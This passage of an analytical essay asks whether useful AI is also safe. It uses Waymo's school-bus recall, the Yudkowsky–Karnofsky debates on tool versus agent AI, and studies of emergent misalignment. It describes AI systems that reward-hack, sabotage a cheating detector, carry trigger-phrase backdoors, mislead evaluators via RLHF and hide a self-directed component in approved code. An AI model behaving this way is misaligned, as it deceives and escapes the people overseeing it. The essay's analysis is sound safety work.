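Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The design had not caused this problem before the release.

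Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its fix made the car put staying stopped for the bus ahead of keeping out of the bus's way. The case resembles the route calculation because the car's goals were already badly ranked, but this only showed once its predictions changed.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, the regulator cited the district's count of 19 documented incidents and asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted (Topka, 2025).

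None of this affects the 82% figure, because no car hit anyone. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, complains in Infobae's article that aggregate safety dashboards can understate the importance of unusual cases like these. His complaint is fair, but Waymo's cars still seem to have avoided hundreds of injury crashes.

### Why driving is an easy case

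Usefulness and safety stay close together in driving because of five conditions, and even cars don't meet all of them perfectly.

- The harms are few and known in advance. Nearly all serious harm from a car comes from hitting someone or something.
- Sensors can detect the danger. Uber's software misclassified the woman in Tempe, but the radar picked her up more than five seconds before the crash.
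- Punishment comes quickly. Everyone knows within seconds that a car has crashed. Even the school-bus fault, which caused no crash, took Waymo less than two months from the first known event to a fix across the fleet.
- The damage has limited reach. A crash harms the people at one spot, although a fault in shared software can put thousands of cars at risk at once.
- The car can't influence its judges. Police officers and insurers look at the dents and the video, and the car has no way of talking them round.

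Ordinary engineering works because of conditions like these. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Karnofsky wishes AI safety researchers could test a system, try another method if the test went badly, and be in good shape if it went well. He thinks car safety research mostly looks like this.

Advice on computer code is the most like driving. A program that crashes is like a car that doesn't arrive, and automatic tests can catch the fault in seconds. But a program with a security hole can do everything the user asked, pass every test, and work for years until an attacker finds the weakness. By then other developers may have copied the code into thousands of products. Flattery doesn't affect test results, but an adviser that also writes the tests can make them easier to pass.

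Medical advice meets fewer of the conditions. There are many possible harms, and they depend on the patient's other drugs and illnesses. Many stay hidden until someone orders the right blood test, as with the man who ate sodium bromide for three months. Medicine has partly made up for this with clinical trials and systems for reporting side effects. But these deal with drugs and devices that thousands of people use, and a chatbot can suggest something that nobody has tried. One bad answer usually harms one patient, but the same model may give that answer to everyone who asks, and patients who rate it straight away are judging how it reads.

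Strategic advice, such as how a company should beat a rival or how a government should respond to a threat, meets almost none of them. Nobody can list the harms in advance, they may take years to appear, and they can fall on whole populations. Even afterwards, people will argue about whether the advice was to blame, since they can't rerun events without it. The judges also depend heavily on the adviser's account of its plan, which gives the adviser a way to influence them. There are far more possible strategies than ways to turn a steering wheel, so a powerful search has many more chances to find a harmful one that scores well.

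The car analogy is therefore a reasonable guide only to advisers whose mistakes quickly and visibly make the task itself fail, which excludes many of the advisers people most want.

### The claim that most machine learning is safe

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, the three researchers behind Mobileye's rules, later wrote about AI misalignment more generally. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), they argued that most machine learning then in use did not have the dangerous kind of misalignment, but that careless use of the same technology could produce it.

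One of their examples is a self-driving car. Its designers reward it with a weighted sum:

reward = c₁ × safety + c₂ × usefulness + c₃ × comfort

The safety term penalizes accidents, the usefulness term penalizes driving below the legal speed, and the comfort term penalizes jerky movement. Suppose the designers find a good balance of weights, release millions of cars, and let them keep learning on real roads. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive away at exactly the legal speed. The designers forgot to include a term for carrying people, so the empty cars earn about the highest possible reward by driving smoothly at that speed without accidents.

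Nothing like this thought experiment has happened, but it exposes a gap in the analogy. Avoiding obstacles helps a car arrive, but a designer can reward arriving, or driving fast, without rewarding service to a passenger. The paper also considers the obvious fix of subtracting a very large penalty whenever something catastrophic happens. It notes that this fixes almost any reward in theory, but that it is difficult to write a program that can recognize a catastrophe. A designer who added a harm term to Karnofsky's program would face the same difficulty.

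The central distinction is between *strategic* and *agnostic* misalignment. A strategic learner changes the world during its training in order to raise its reward, as the cars do when they get rid of their passengers. An agnostic learner only fits patterns in data, and any harm comes later as a side effect. The paper's example is Netflix, whose improved recommendations led to binge-watching. The paper sets such harms aside because every technology has them. For example, robot cars might cause unrest by putting drivers out of work, but so might a machine without AI.

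They then prove that learning from data is never strategic. In this kind of learning, a system receives examples, such as photographs with labels, and training improves its guesses at the labels. A guess doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In the proof, a hypothetical verifier judges whether the sequence of examples is acceptable or catastrophic, without seeing the guesses. Since guesses can't change the sequence, no system trained this way can turn it from acceptable to catastrophic.

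The proof is correct, but the result is true almost by definition because the verifier never checks the system's output. A model that learned only to predict text and then recommended sodium bromide would count as non-strategic, and the poisoning would count as a side effect. The paper openly acknowledges that agnostic learners can still cause catastrophes. It uses "safe" to mean only that training gives the system no reason to manipulate the world, so the theorem does not support the aim claim.

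It is also dated. In 2020 it was fair to say that most machine learning systems in use, such as image recognizers and translators, learned from data. The language models that now give advice start that way, but developers then train them further with rewards. The paper warned about similar training, using the example of a chatbot that learns from masses of web text, is released to hundreds of millions of users, and then keeps learning from a reward for making them happy. The chatbot might discover that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and steer its users towards a careless life. The paper treated reward-based training in the real world as categorically unsafe.

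Developers can avoid some of that danger by applying the rewards before release. This is closer to the paper's remaining case, in which a system learns by trial and error inside a simulator. That case relies on what the paper calls the *human validator assumption*, that a person who watches a simulated sequence of events can tell whether it is acceptable. If the assumption holds, a person can check the system by watching randomly chosen sequences. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 sequences are bad, they have to watch about 3,000 and find nothing wrong with any of them. For fewer than 1 in a million, they have to watch about 3 million.

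The authors doubted that the assumption would hold widely. Anyone can see that something is wrong when cars drive off without their passengers, but a person reading the chatbot's conversations might never notice a slow decline in its users' intelligence. They left the question of when people can be trusted as validators to future work, and thought developers could probably justify the assumption only in narrow applications.

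Driving is such an application, and even there people get simple judgements wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January, after the recall. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were getting on. This account is preliminary, and the investigation was still open in March 2026.

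## Knowing what is safe and aiming at it

In Tempe, Uber's software predicted the collision but didn't brake hard, because its designers had programmed it to wait. An adviser could similarly predict that a suggestion will hurt someone and still propose it, because nothing in its training ties its predictions to its proposals. The aim claim is that training for usefulness will create that tie.

Yudkowsky denied this in 2013, in the transcript that Open Philanthropy published. He attributed Amodei's correlation between safe AI and working AI entirely to the fact that an AI has to work in order to be safe, and said there is no converse rule that "to actually work it has to be safe". By "safe" he seems to have meant more than harmless, since a broken machine may hurt nobody but still couldn't be trusted with a powerful task.

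An invented example shows how the two men could both be right. Suppose developers try 100 designs, of which 40 work. Ten of the 40 are safe, and none of the 60 broken ones is safe in Yudkowsky's sense. Before testing, any given design has a 10% chance of being safe. If it turns out to work, the chance rises to 10/40, or 25%. Working and being safe are therefore correlated, yet three-quarters of the working designs are unsafe. The one-way rule would also hold if 38 of the 40 working designs were safe, but then it would hardly matter. To show that it matters, Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect many systems that work and are unsafe.

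### Why the world corrects beliefs but not goals

Steinhardt asked Yudkowsky why he thought values were more fragile than beliefs. If a system learns what people want in the same way that it learns everything else, Steinhardt argued, then a fault that spoils its values should spoil its other knowledge too. Yudkowsky said that the difference was "does reality bite back?" An AI that came to believe that things fall upward would make predictions that failed, and either its healthy parts would detect the faulty one or the whole machine would break down. But if something altered a tenth of its utility function, the other nine-tenths could not detect that the new part was wrong.

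The warehouse adviser can illustrate this. Suppose it isn't sure whether poison gas has a 0.10 or a 0.30 chance of seriously harming someone, and considers both equally likely. Ten warehouses use the gas and three report serious harm. Each harmful case is three times as likely if the true risk is 0.30, and each harmless case is 0.70/0.90 times as likely. Together they favour the higher figure by

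3³ × (0.70/0.90)⁷ ≈ 27 × 0.172 ≈ 4.6 to 1

Data from a few dozen more warehouses would nearly settle the question. The adviser corrects its belief without being told that injuries are bad.

Now suppose that the AI's forecast is right, at 0.30, but somebody set the weight on harm at 10 instead of 100, so it recommends the gas. Serious harm follows in about three warehouses out of ten, as forecast. Because the forecast was right, the AI learns nothing from the injuries, and anyone who objects to them has to change the weight.

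Steinhardt objected that companies would have good reason to get goals right long before anyone built a superhuman AI. He expected that as people wanted machines to do more complicated things, they would find ways to specify goals without writing them out by hand. He described research in which an expert drives a vehicle and a program infers what the expert was trying to achieve, for example that smooth road is good, bumpy road is worse and leaving the road is terrible. Yudkowsky established that the researchers had sorted the types of road for the program beforehand, then asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years.

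Steinhardt's forecast has held up better. Developers now routinely train language models on people's judgements of their answers, which shapes the models' goals without anyone having to write them down. This training provides some of the correction that reality doesn't, but it comes from people, who have blind spots.

### The smile example

Yudkowsky's example of a goal that nobody corrects in time was a system that makes people smile. It makes them happy 10,000 times, until it can produce smiley faces without people. He called this a context change, and the system's goal is the same before and after it.

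Steinhardt asked why this particular assumption should break when everything else had worked. The example could as easily have been a system that relied on google.com and failed when Google changed its address. His argument that fragile systems break before they become powerful is sound when the failure is one of knowledge. But the change doesn't break the smile system. It produces more smiles than before, and only the people who relied on it were mistaken.

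Amodei objected that it was weird for programmers who could build a system with such a detailed model of people to also give it such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers hadn't known what its goal was. They had a record of good behaviour but couldn't see inside the system well enough to learn what produced it. He would trust such a record while conditions stayed the same. If someone draws from the same barrel 1,000 times without a failure, the next draw will very probably be fine too. But a system that has just gained new powers is drawing from a different barrel, and even 10,000 good results from the old one are little evidence about the new one.

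In 2013 the example looked contrived because it was natural to picture programmers writing a goal into the code. Developers of language models work more as Yudkowsky described. They reward answers, observe what the model then does, and only partly understand why. Amodei's doubt still has some merit, because developers who test a system under varied conditions may catch a crude goal while the system is weak. The 10,000 trials are misleading only if they are all alike in the respect that matters.

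### What Steinhardt conceded

The discussion then turned to which concepts a powerful AI would form by itself. Yudkowsky distinguished concepts that help with prediction from those that depend on what someone values. A system that mixes up fire and magnetism will make bad predictions. But consider Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over keeping her alive. People could know every fact about her condition and still disagree about whether she counted as a person, because the answer depends on what they value.

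Steinhardt agreed that a system can't learn what values to have from facts about the world unless someone ties those values to a source of feedback. But he expected an AI to form concepts of all the things people care about, because it would need them to predict what people will do. "There just won't be any connection that ties that to actions," he said, so the AI would recognize the concepts but carry on with whatever it was doing.

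This concedes most of what the critics need, because Steinhardt accepts a strong form of the knowledge claim but also says that the knowledge might go unused.

Yudkowsky thought that even the knowledge would come in an awkward form, because a machine that predicts people would naturally learn the concept "what humans agree with", which includes whatever fools them into agreeing. Karnofsky asked if there was really no natural difference between what makes people say "yay" and what they would call flourishing on reflection. Amodei thought there was, because what happens in the brain of a crack addict differs from what happens in the brain of someone living a fulfilled life, and a system that dealt with people over a long period might need to know the difference. Yudkowsky asked why a machine would need to know this if its only goal was to manipulate people.

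Steinhardt proposed something in between. People might agree to a plan because they thought it through, because of an emotional appeal, or because someone interfered with their brains, and a good predictor would distinguish these cases. The machine would have a concept of what a person actually wants, but this would be one of perhaps a thousand concepts, and the machine might not give it any special role. On this account, someone still has to identify the right concept and connect it to the machine's choices. This is much less work than creating the concept from scratch, and it is roughly what developers now try to do with language models.

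### The orthogonality thesis

Steinhardt's idle concept is possible because of a more general principle, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. "Orthogonal" here means independent. For example, a machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and have no other goal.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts the thesis in an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He disagrees with a common newspaper objection, close to Pinker's, that a machine clever enough to turn everyone into paperclips would be clever enough to know that it shouldn't, because a machine may know exactly what people would prefer and still do something else.

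But the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist in principle, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Some pessimists argue that most possible goals would be disastrous if a powerful system pursued them, so a powerful system will probably have a disastrous one. Garfinkel replies that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 20 windows that can each be open or closed, there are 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and only one has every window closed. But airlines fly with the windows closed, because engineers don't choose combinations at random.

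According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, but someone can accept this and still believe that ordinary training produces good aims nearly every time. Whether it does depends on how well the process that produces AI systems picks out the good ones. Aircraft makers, for example, immediately notice a fault as obvious as an open window.

### Garfinkel's entanglement argument

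Garfinkel gives a reason to lean that way. He argues that, in practice, the same work usually produces both an AI's capabilities and its goals. He thinks the classic discussions treat these as separate projects, with one group building ever smarter machines while another has to work out what goals to give them before a deadline.

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and cuts off the current. The strip makes it useful to describe the thermostat as trying to keep the temperature steady, and also lets it do so. Similarly, the rules that programmers wrote for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gave it both the aim of winning and the ability to win. At first, a system that learns from rewards behaves more or less at random, so it makes little sense to say it has a goal. As training goes on, it starts to look as if it is trying to do something, and at the same time it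 gets better at doing it.

His main example is a house-cleaning robot. Suppose its developers reward it for reducing the amount of dust. In simulation, the robot will throw out valuable objects that happen to be dusty and rip open couch cushions to reach the dust inside. The developers can add a term for throwing out the right things, but they will struggle to write code that separates rubbish from keepsakes. Nobody would sell this robot, so the developers first need better ways of conveying what people want, such as learning from human feedback or from watching a person clean. Useful products therefore have to wait for progress on specifying goals, which reduces the danger that an extremely capable dust-minimizer will arrive while researchers are still working on its goals.

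Howie Lempel, the interviewer, asked whether this depended on the robot having such a narrow job. Garfinkel didn't think so, because generality comes in degrees. The robot might also go to the shops, check its owner's email, fill in the calendar and eventually help to plan military invasions. He saw no point in that progression where its goals and abilities would diverge.

A torn cushion is easy to see, but Garfinkel also discusses a harder case, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of an AI that plans cities. A crude reward would produce nonsense that no city would adopt. But developers might get the system to behave roughly as a human planner would while its aims still differed in a way that nobody could detect in the plans. Garfinkel calls this an "unhappy valley". He also accepts that a destructive person might deliberately continue where sane developers would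 stop, and that a system with the right goals can still have accidents, as human cleaners sometimes set houses on fire.

The entanglement argument therefore supports the aim claim wherever bad aims make a product visibly bad. Training ties capability to conduct that the evaluator judges to be good, which is nearly the same as good conduct in the house example but may not be in the city example.

Language models also fit the argument less well than the thermostat does. They get most of their knowledge from predicting text, before anyone rewards them for helping a user. Developers can then train copies of the same model to behave in quite different ways. Much of the capability therefore exists before the aim does, although the two are still partly connected because this second stage also teaches skills.

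### What language models changed

In 2020, Garfinkel predicted that a machine would learn the common-sense reading of English commands if developers trained it on examples of people responding to requests, or rewarded it for doing what the person wanted. That prediction has held up well. In many of the old thought experiments, a machine takes a command literally and causes a disaster, but Garfinkel couldn't see how developers would end up with such a machine.

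Three years later Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He was careful about what he credited them with believing, and his argument depends on keeping three things apart:

- An AI may understand human values without people being able to use that understanding, because it could lie or stay silent.
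- An AI may tell people, when they ask, which outcomes are good and which are bad.
- An AI may care about those values, in the sense that it acts to promote them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted the first and had always thought the third was difficult. His argument was about the second, which MIRI had described as a serious problem in its own right and which GPT-4 seemed close to solving at about the level of an average person. He cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares had called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and had said the first difficulty in the scene was that Mickey's instruction left out the other things he cares about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically when asked to fill a cauldron.

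In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. Getting something into an AI's preferences is a different task from getting it into its predictions. Barnett objected that he had made this distinction himself.

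Much of the dispute was about *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. Its narrator wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. Readers often took the essay as a prediction that machines wouldn't understand such wishes. In 2024 Yudkowsky answered that the device in the story isn't an AI, and that the essay is about how much information a system's preferences have to contain. He used 13,333 bits as a stand-in, the equivalent of that many yes-or-no answers, and said the problem would be the same with any number between a hundred and a billion. A superintelligence would certainly have this information among its beliefs, but somebody would still have to get it into the system's preferences.

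One participant in the 2023 discussion argued for the optimists that if a language model already contains the information, a programmer doesn't have to enter 13,333 bits, because one line of code that asks the model what is good is enough. A critic objected that a line of code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Another commenter replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that decides.

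The optimists have the stronger case on this narrow point. Karnofsky's program needed a way to score outcomes for harm, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a program that recognizes a catastrophe. A language model can now do both reasonably well for outcomes that can be described in words. But the line of code only uses the model to evaluate outcomes. Someone still has to build a planner that follows those evaluations, and the evaluations have to stay reliable on plans unlike anything in the model's training data.

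A year later, Barnett restated his view in terms of what models do. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, which is more than understanding them. A reply to Yudkowsky's 2024 comment makes the same point and adds a counterexample credited to the writer Gwern. Language models tended to answer requests for a poem that doesn't rhyme with one that does, though they may well have had the information that the user hadn't asked for this. The error is harmless, but it is the same gap between knowledge and action that Steinhardt described.

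So language models strongly support the knowledge claim, and they show that developers can get models to act on that knowledge in ordinary use. They support the aim claim less strongly, because developers trained them to refuse harmful requests as well as to help. Their good conduct therefore doesn't show how they would behave if trained only to help.

Vojta Kovarik, who largely shared MIRI's position, granted in the 2023 discussion that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was always getting powerful systems to care robustly, so that they don't also pursue something else, don't aim for approval instead, and don't break down when they search much harder for good results. An opponent asked Yudkowsky at what capability level models would start to misread people's wishes. The opponent also asked whether it would count against his theory if a model as able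 as a top human at months of remote work still did what people meant and let them switch it off. The demand for a level is fair, because without one, good behaviour by existing models could never count against the theory.

Another reply pointed out that AI systems came to understand human values well enough to be aimed at them before becoming dangerously capable, although the opposite order had once seemed likely. Developers can therefore work on aiming systems at those values while mistakes are still survivable.

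### Training on one bad habit

Experiments since 2025 show what happens when someone damages the connection. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) briefly trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples mention ethics, violence or AI.

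The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, and most answers were still normal.

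Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was the same, the model apparently generalized from the implied willingness to deceive someone who had asked for help. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, even to unrelated questions, when someone included the phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

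Other groups soon got the same result with bad advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and about 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In a version of the original study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

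In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the bad training. They found a few patterns that had grown stronger. The most important one was also active when the model processed text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. This suggests that training on one bad habit strengthens a general character the model had already learned from text, and that this character then affects its answers on other topics.

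If so, useful and safe conduct partly depend on the same internal causes, which would be some of the best evidence for a modest version of the aim claim. Teaching a model to serve its users honestly in one field may improve its conduct in fields that no evaluator has checked. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour. If good conduct spreads the way bad conduct does, a developer doesn't have to list every possible harm.

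But shared causes also spread mistakes. In these experiments, a few thousand examples made a model act against its users, though it could still write fluent answers and working code. Its knowledge of what harms people didn't have to change. This fits the orthogonality thesis better than it fits the hope that capability keeps a model's aims good.

Researchers chose the bad examples on purpose in those studies, so Anthropic tested whether a model could pick up the same problem by earning rewards in training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in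 other settings. It tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials when asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

The instruction changed what the cheating implied, much as the security class did for the insecure code, but the cheating was no less effective. Developers can use such an instruction when they know that a reward is faulty, but not when a suggestion looks useful and its harm is hidden from whoever scores it. For example, a user who only wanted a working program could have run the insecure code, been satisfied and given it full marks.

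## Suggestions that people cannot check

People can read an AI adviser's suggestion and decline it, a safeguard that a self-driving car lacks. Anyone who knew what bromide does to people would have ignored ChatGPT's answer. If people could always recognize a harmful suggestion, it would hardly matter whether a useful adviser was also a safe one, because users would reject the harmful suggestions themselves. Developers also rely on people's judgement during training.

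### A route the driver can refuse

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model for a safe adviser. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, displays one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of part of his critique of the institute, explains that tools and agents can do all the same calculations and differ only in the last step. An agent takes the best action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and other actions that scored well.

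Karnofsky thought that programmers could make nearly all modern software either display its results or act on them. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply have displayed its top answers with a score for each. He accepted that such a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, because it isn't instructed to maximize anything through what it displays.

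Route suggestions work well because drivers can check them. Drivers can see the whole plan on one screen and often know the area, and a wrong turn wastes only a few minutes. In the 2013 Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky predicted that people would follow the recommendations of a far more powerful planner without really understanding them. Steinhardt replied that he never did this with Google Maps, because "Its suggestions are so bad." His joke supports Yudkowsky's prediction, since people who check advice that is often wrong have less reason to check an adviser that has been right for years.

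### Plans that are hard to explain

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Among other things, he objected to the last line of Karnofsky's program, which reports the leading action to the user. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn, and you ask why. The full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. Or suppose a planner gives you a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't even verify for themselves that the protein would fold into the predicted shape.

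That example is now out of date. Since 2021, researchers have been able to use DeepMind's AlphaFold to predict the shapes of many proteins, and they can also make a protein and examine it in a laboratory. But AlphaFold is itself an AI system, and knowing a protein's shape is not enough to know what it will do to a patient over ten years.

A different example in the same reply supports Karnofsky's view. Mathematicians and computer scientists needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. No one could find such short solutions by intuition, but a child can check one by making the moves and looking at the cube. A suggestion can therefore be far beyond what people could have found and still be easy to check. Review fails when checking is hard, for example because the result takes years to appear or includes effects that nobody is looking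 for.

Karnofsky could answer that the program should be required to explain itself clearly. Yudkowsky thought this would create a new problem, because someone would have to define a good explanation in a way that a program can score. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports with near certainty that he will soon die of it. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment. A system could produce this report if its developers rewarded it for accurate predictions and cheap solutions. If they rewarded only the final outcome, it might tell the patient something false because believing it would lead him to do the right thing.

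Karnofsky's program avoids this by displaying its chosen plan according to fixed rules. But if the plan is very complicated, people may be unable to read the display. A system that instead looks for the explanation people find most convincing is optimizing their reactions. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely how much safety human approval of a suggestion adds.

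By 2013 Karnofsky considered this a good argument. He restated it as a choice between trusting a system whose reasoning nobody can follow and discarding it. A second system that explains the first would have to be intelligent itself, so it might manipulate people too. He still thought a readable display might be possible and that the institute should have made it a major topic.

### The malaria cure

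Yudkowsky gave the group a case in which the advice works. People ask a planner for code to run a protein facility that will help them cure malaria. The code does what they asked, but it also contains the seed of a small AI, which helps to cure malaria and then goes on to do other things. The planner discloses the seed in its explanation as something like a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", but the explanation is so hard to follow that people give up and run the code.

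On the definitions used so far, this suggestion is useful and unsafe. No one lied, and a person approved it.

Amodei thought that tools for displaying the planner's internal state should catch the problem, because a system that understands the world should distinguish a facility that makes proteins from something as different as an AI that pursues its own projects. He also proposed a way to find the difference without reading the code. At some point, the planner's forecast with the small AI will diverge from its forecast without it. If the planner displays its forecasts, people can see the divergence and reject the plan.

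The forecasts might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Years after start | Malaria cases, with / without the component | Share of world computing power used, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million / 110 million | 0.01% / 0.01% |
| 5 | 1 million / 3 million | 2% / 0.01% |
| 20 | 0 / 0 | 90% / 0.01% |

Anyone reading the right-hand column would stop the project. Someone who looked only at malaria cases would conclude that the component helps.

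Yudkowsky agreed that people could catch some errors this way, including ones that the AI didn't classify as errors. But he imagined that somebody had already limited the planner to one-year forecasts, believing this would prevent it from making long-term plans. In the table, the two computing figures are identical after a year. Steinhardt found this objection strange and asked why anyone would impose such a limit. Yudkowsky answered that everybody has a different list of safety measures and that the lists contradict each other.

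He then described a case with no time limit. Someone asks what colour the sky will be in 20 years, and the system replies that there won't be a sky, because tiny machines will have consumed the Earth. When asked why, it gives a 20-page explanation. Amodei said that people would reject the plan and preferably redesign the AI. Yudkowsky then supposed that every plan led to the same forecast, and that the system predicted the same disaster even if people switched it off. Amodei would still switch it off unless he had very high confidence in its concepts, values and honesty.

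Amodei's argument is stronger if the forecasts are honest and people know what to compare. The comparison takes little effort, and people can make it without understanding the component, but they have to suspect that component first. If they don't suspect a particular part, a design with 1,000 parts needs 1,000 comparisons, which a computer could run, and another 499,500 to test every pair of parts that might be harmful only together. Someone also has to choose which consequences to display. The table includes computing power because its author knew what the component was.

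### Taking the person out

Even a perfect display doesn't protect people if no one reads it, and Tallinn pointed out how easily this could happen in an email of 13 May 2011. He imagined a "master" program that repeatedly queries an adviser for the packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends them. The master program needs no intelligence, so a few lines of code are enough to turn an adviser into an agent.

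Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn pressed him, he accepted that adding a loop to carry out a program's suggestions would probably be trivial, but said that a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn also predicted that groups with competing advisers would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think this mattered much, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to win before competition developed.

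Tallinn was right about the temptation. Waymo, owned by the same company as Google Maps, has connected route planning to thousands of cars. Yudkowsky's reply had already given examples of software that never asks permission, such as programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares in microseconds. In his view, programmers include a human when the advice is worth the delay, which it usually isn't. Gwern goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that AIs that only advise people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than ones that act. An advisory AI might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the owner's resources, including the AI.

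By 2026, products that run the loop are ordinary. In a typical AI agent, a language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or opening a web page. A surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a site that campaigns against building superhuman AI, attributes the shift to business reasons and user demand, which seems right.

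Many agents still let users approve each action, but people tire of doing so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. They had switched from approving actions in advance to watching for problems. This is a sensible way to supervise work that they can undo, but it doesn't protect against a first action that does lasting damage.

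### What approval rewards

Karnofsky assumed that nothing in a tool's instructions would favour tricking the user. Training on evaluators' scores weakens that assumption. The usual form of this training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict people's ratings and its predictions serve as rewards. RLHF favours suggestions that look good to an evaluator, and these are the same as good suggestions only as long as the evaluator can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

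Suppose a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly. Evaluators approve 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its overall approval is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%

If a model answers half of its questions correctly, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. Training could raise this rate by making more answers correct. If the model got 60% right, approval would rise to 66%. Training could also make the wrong answers more persuasive. If evaluators approved 50% of those instead of 30%, approval would rise to 70% with no gain in accuracy. Persuasion earns the higher reward in this example, and it may also be easier to learn than accuracy when the questions are very hard. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned approval.

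Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody designs the training to cause it. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. They compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

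The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

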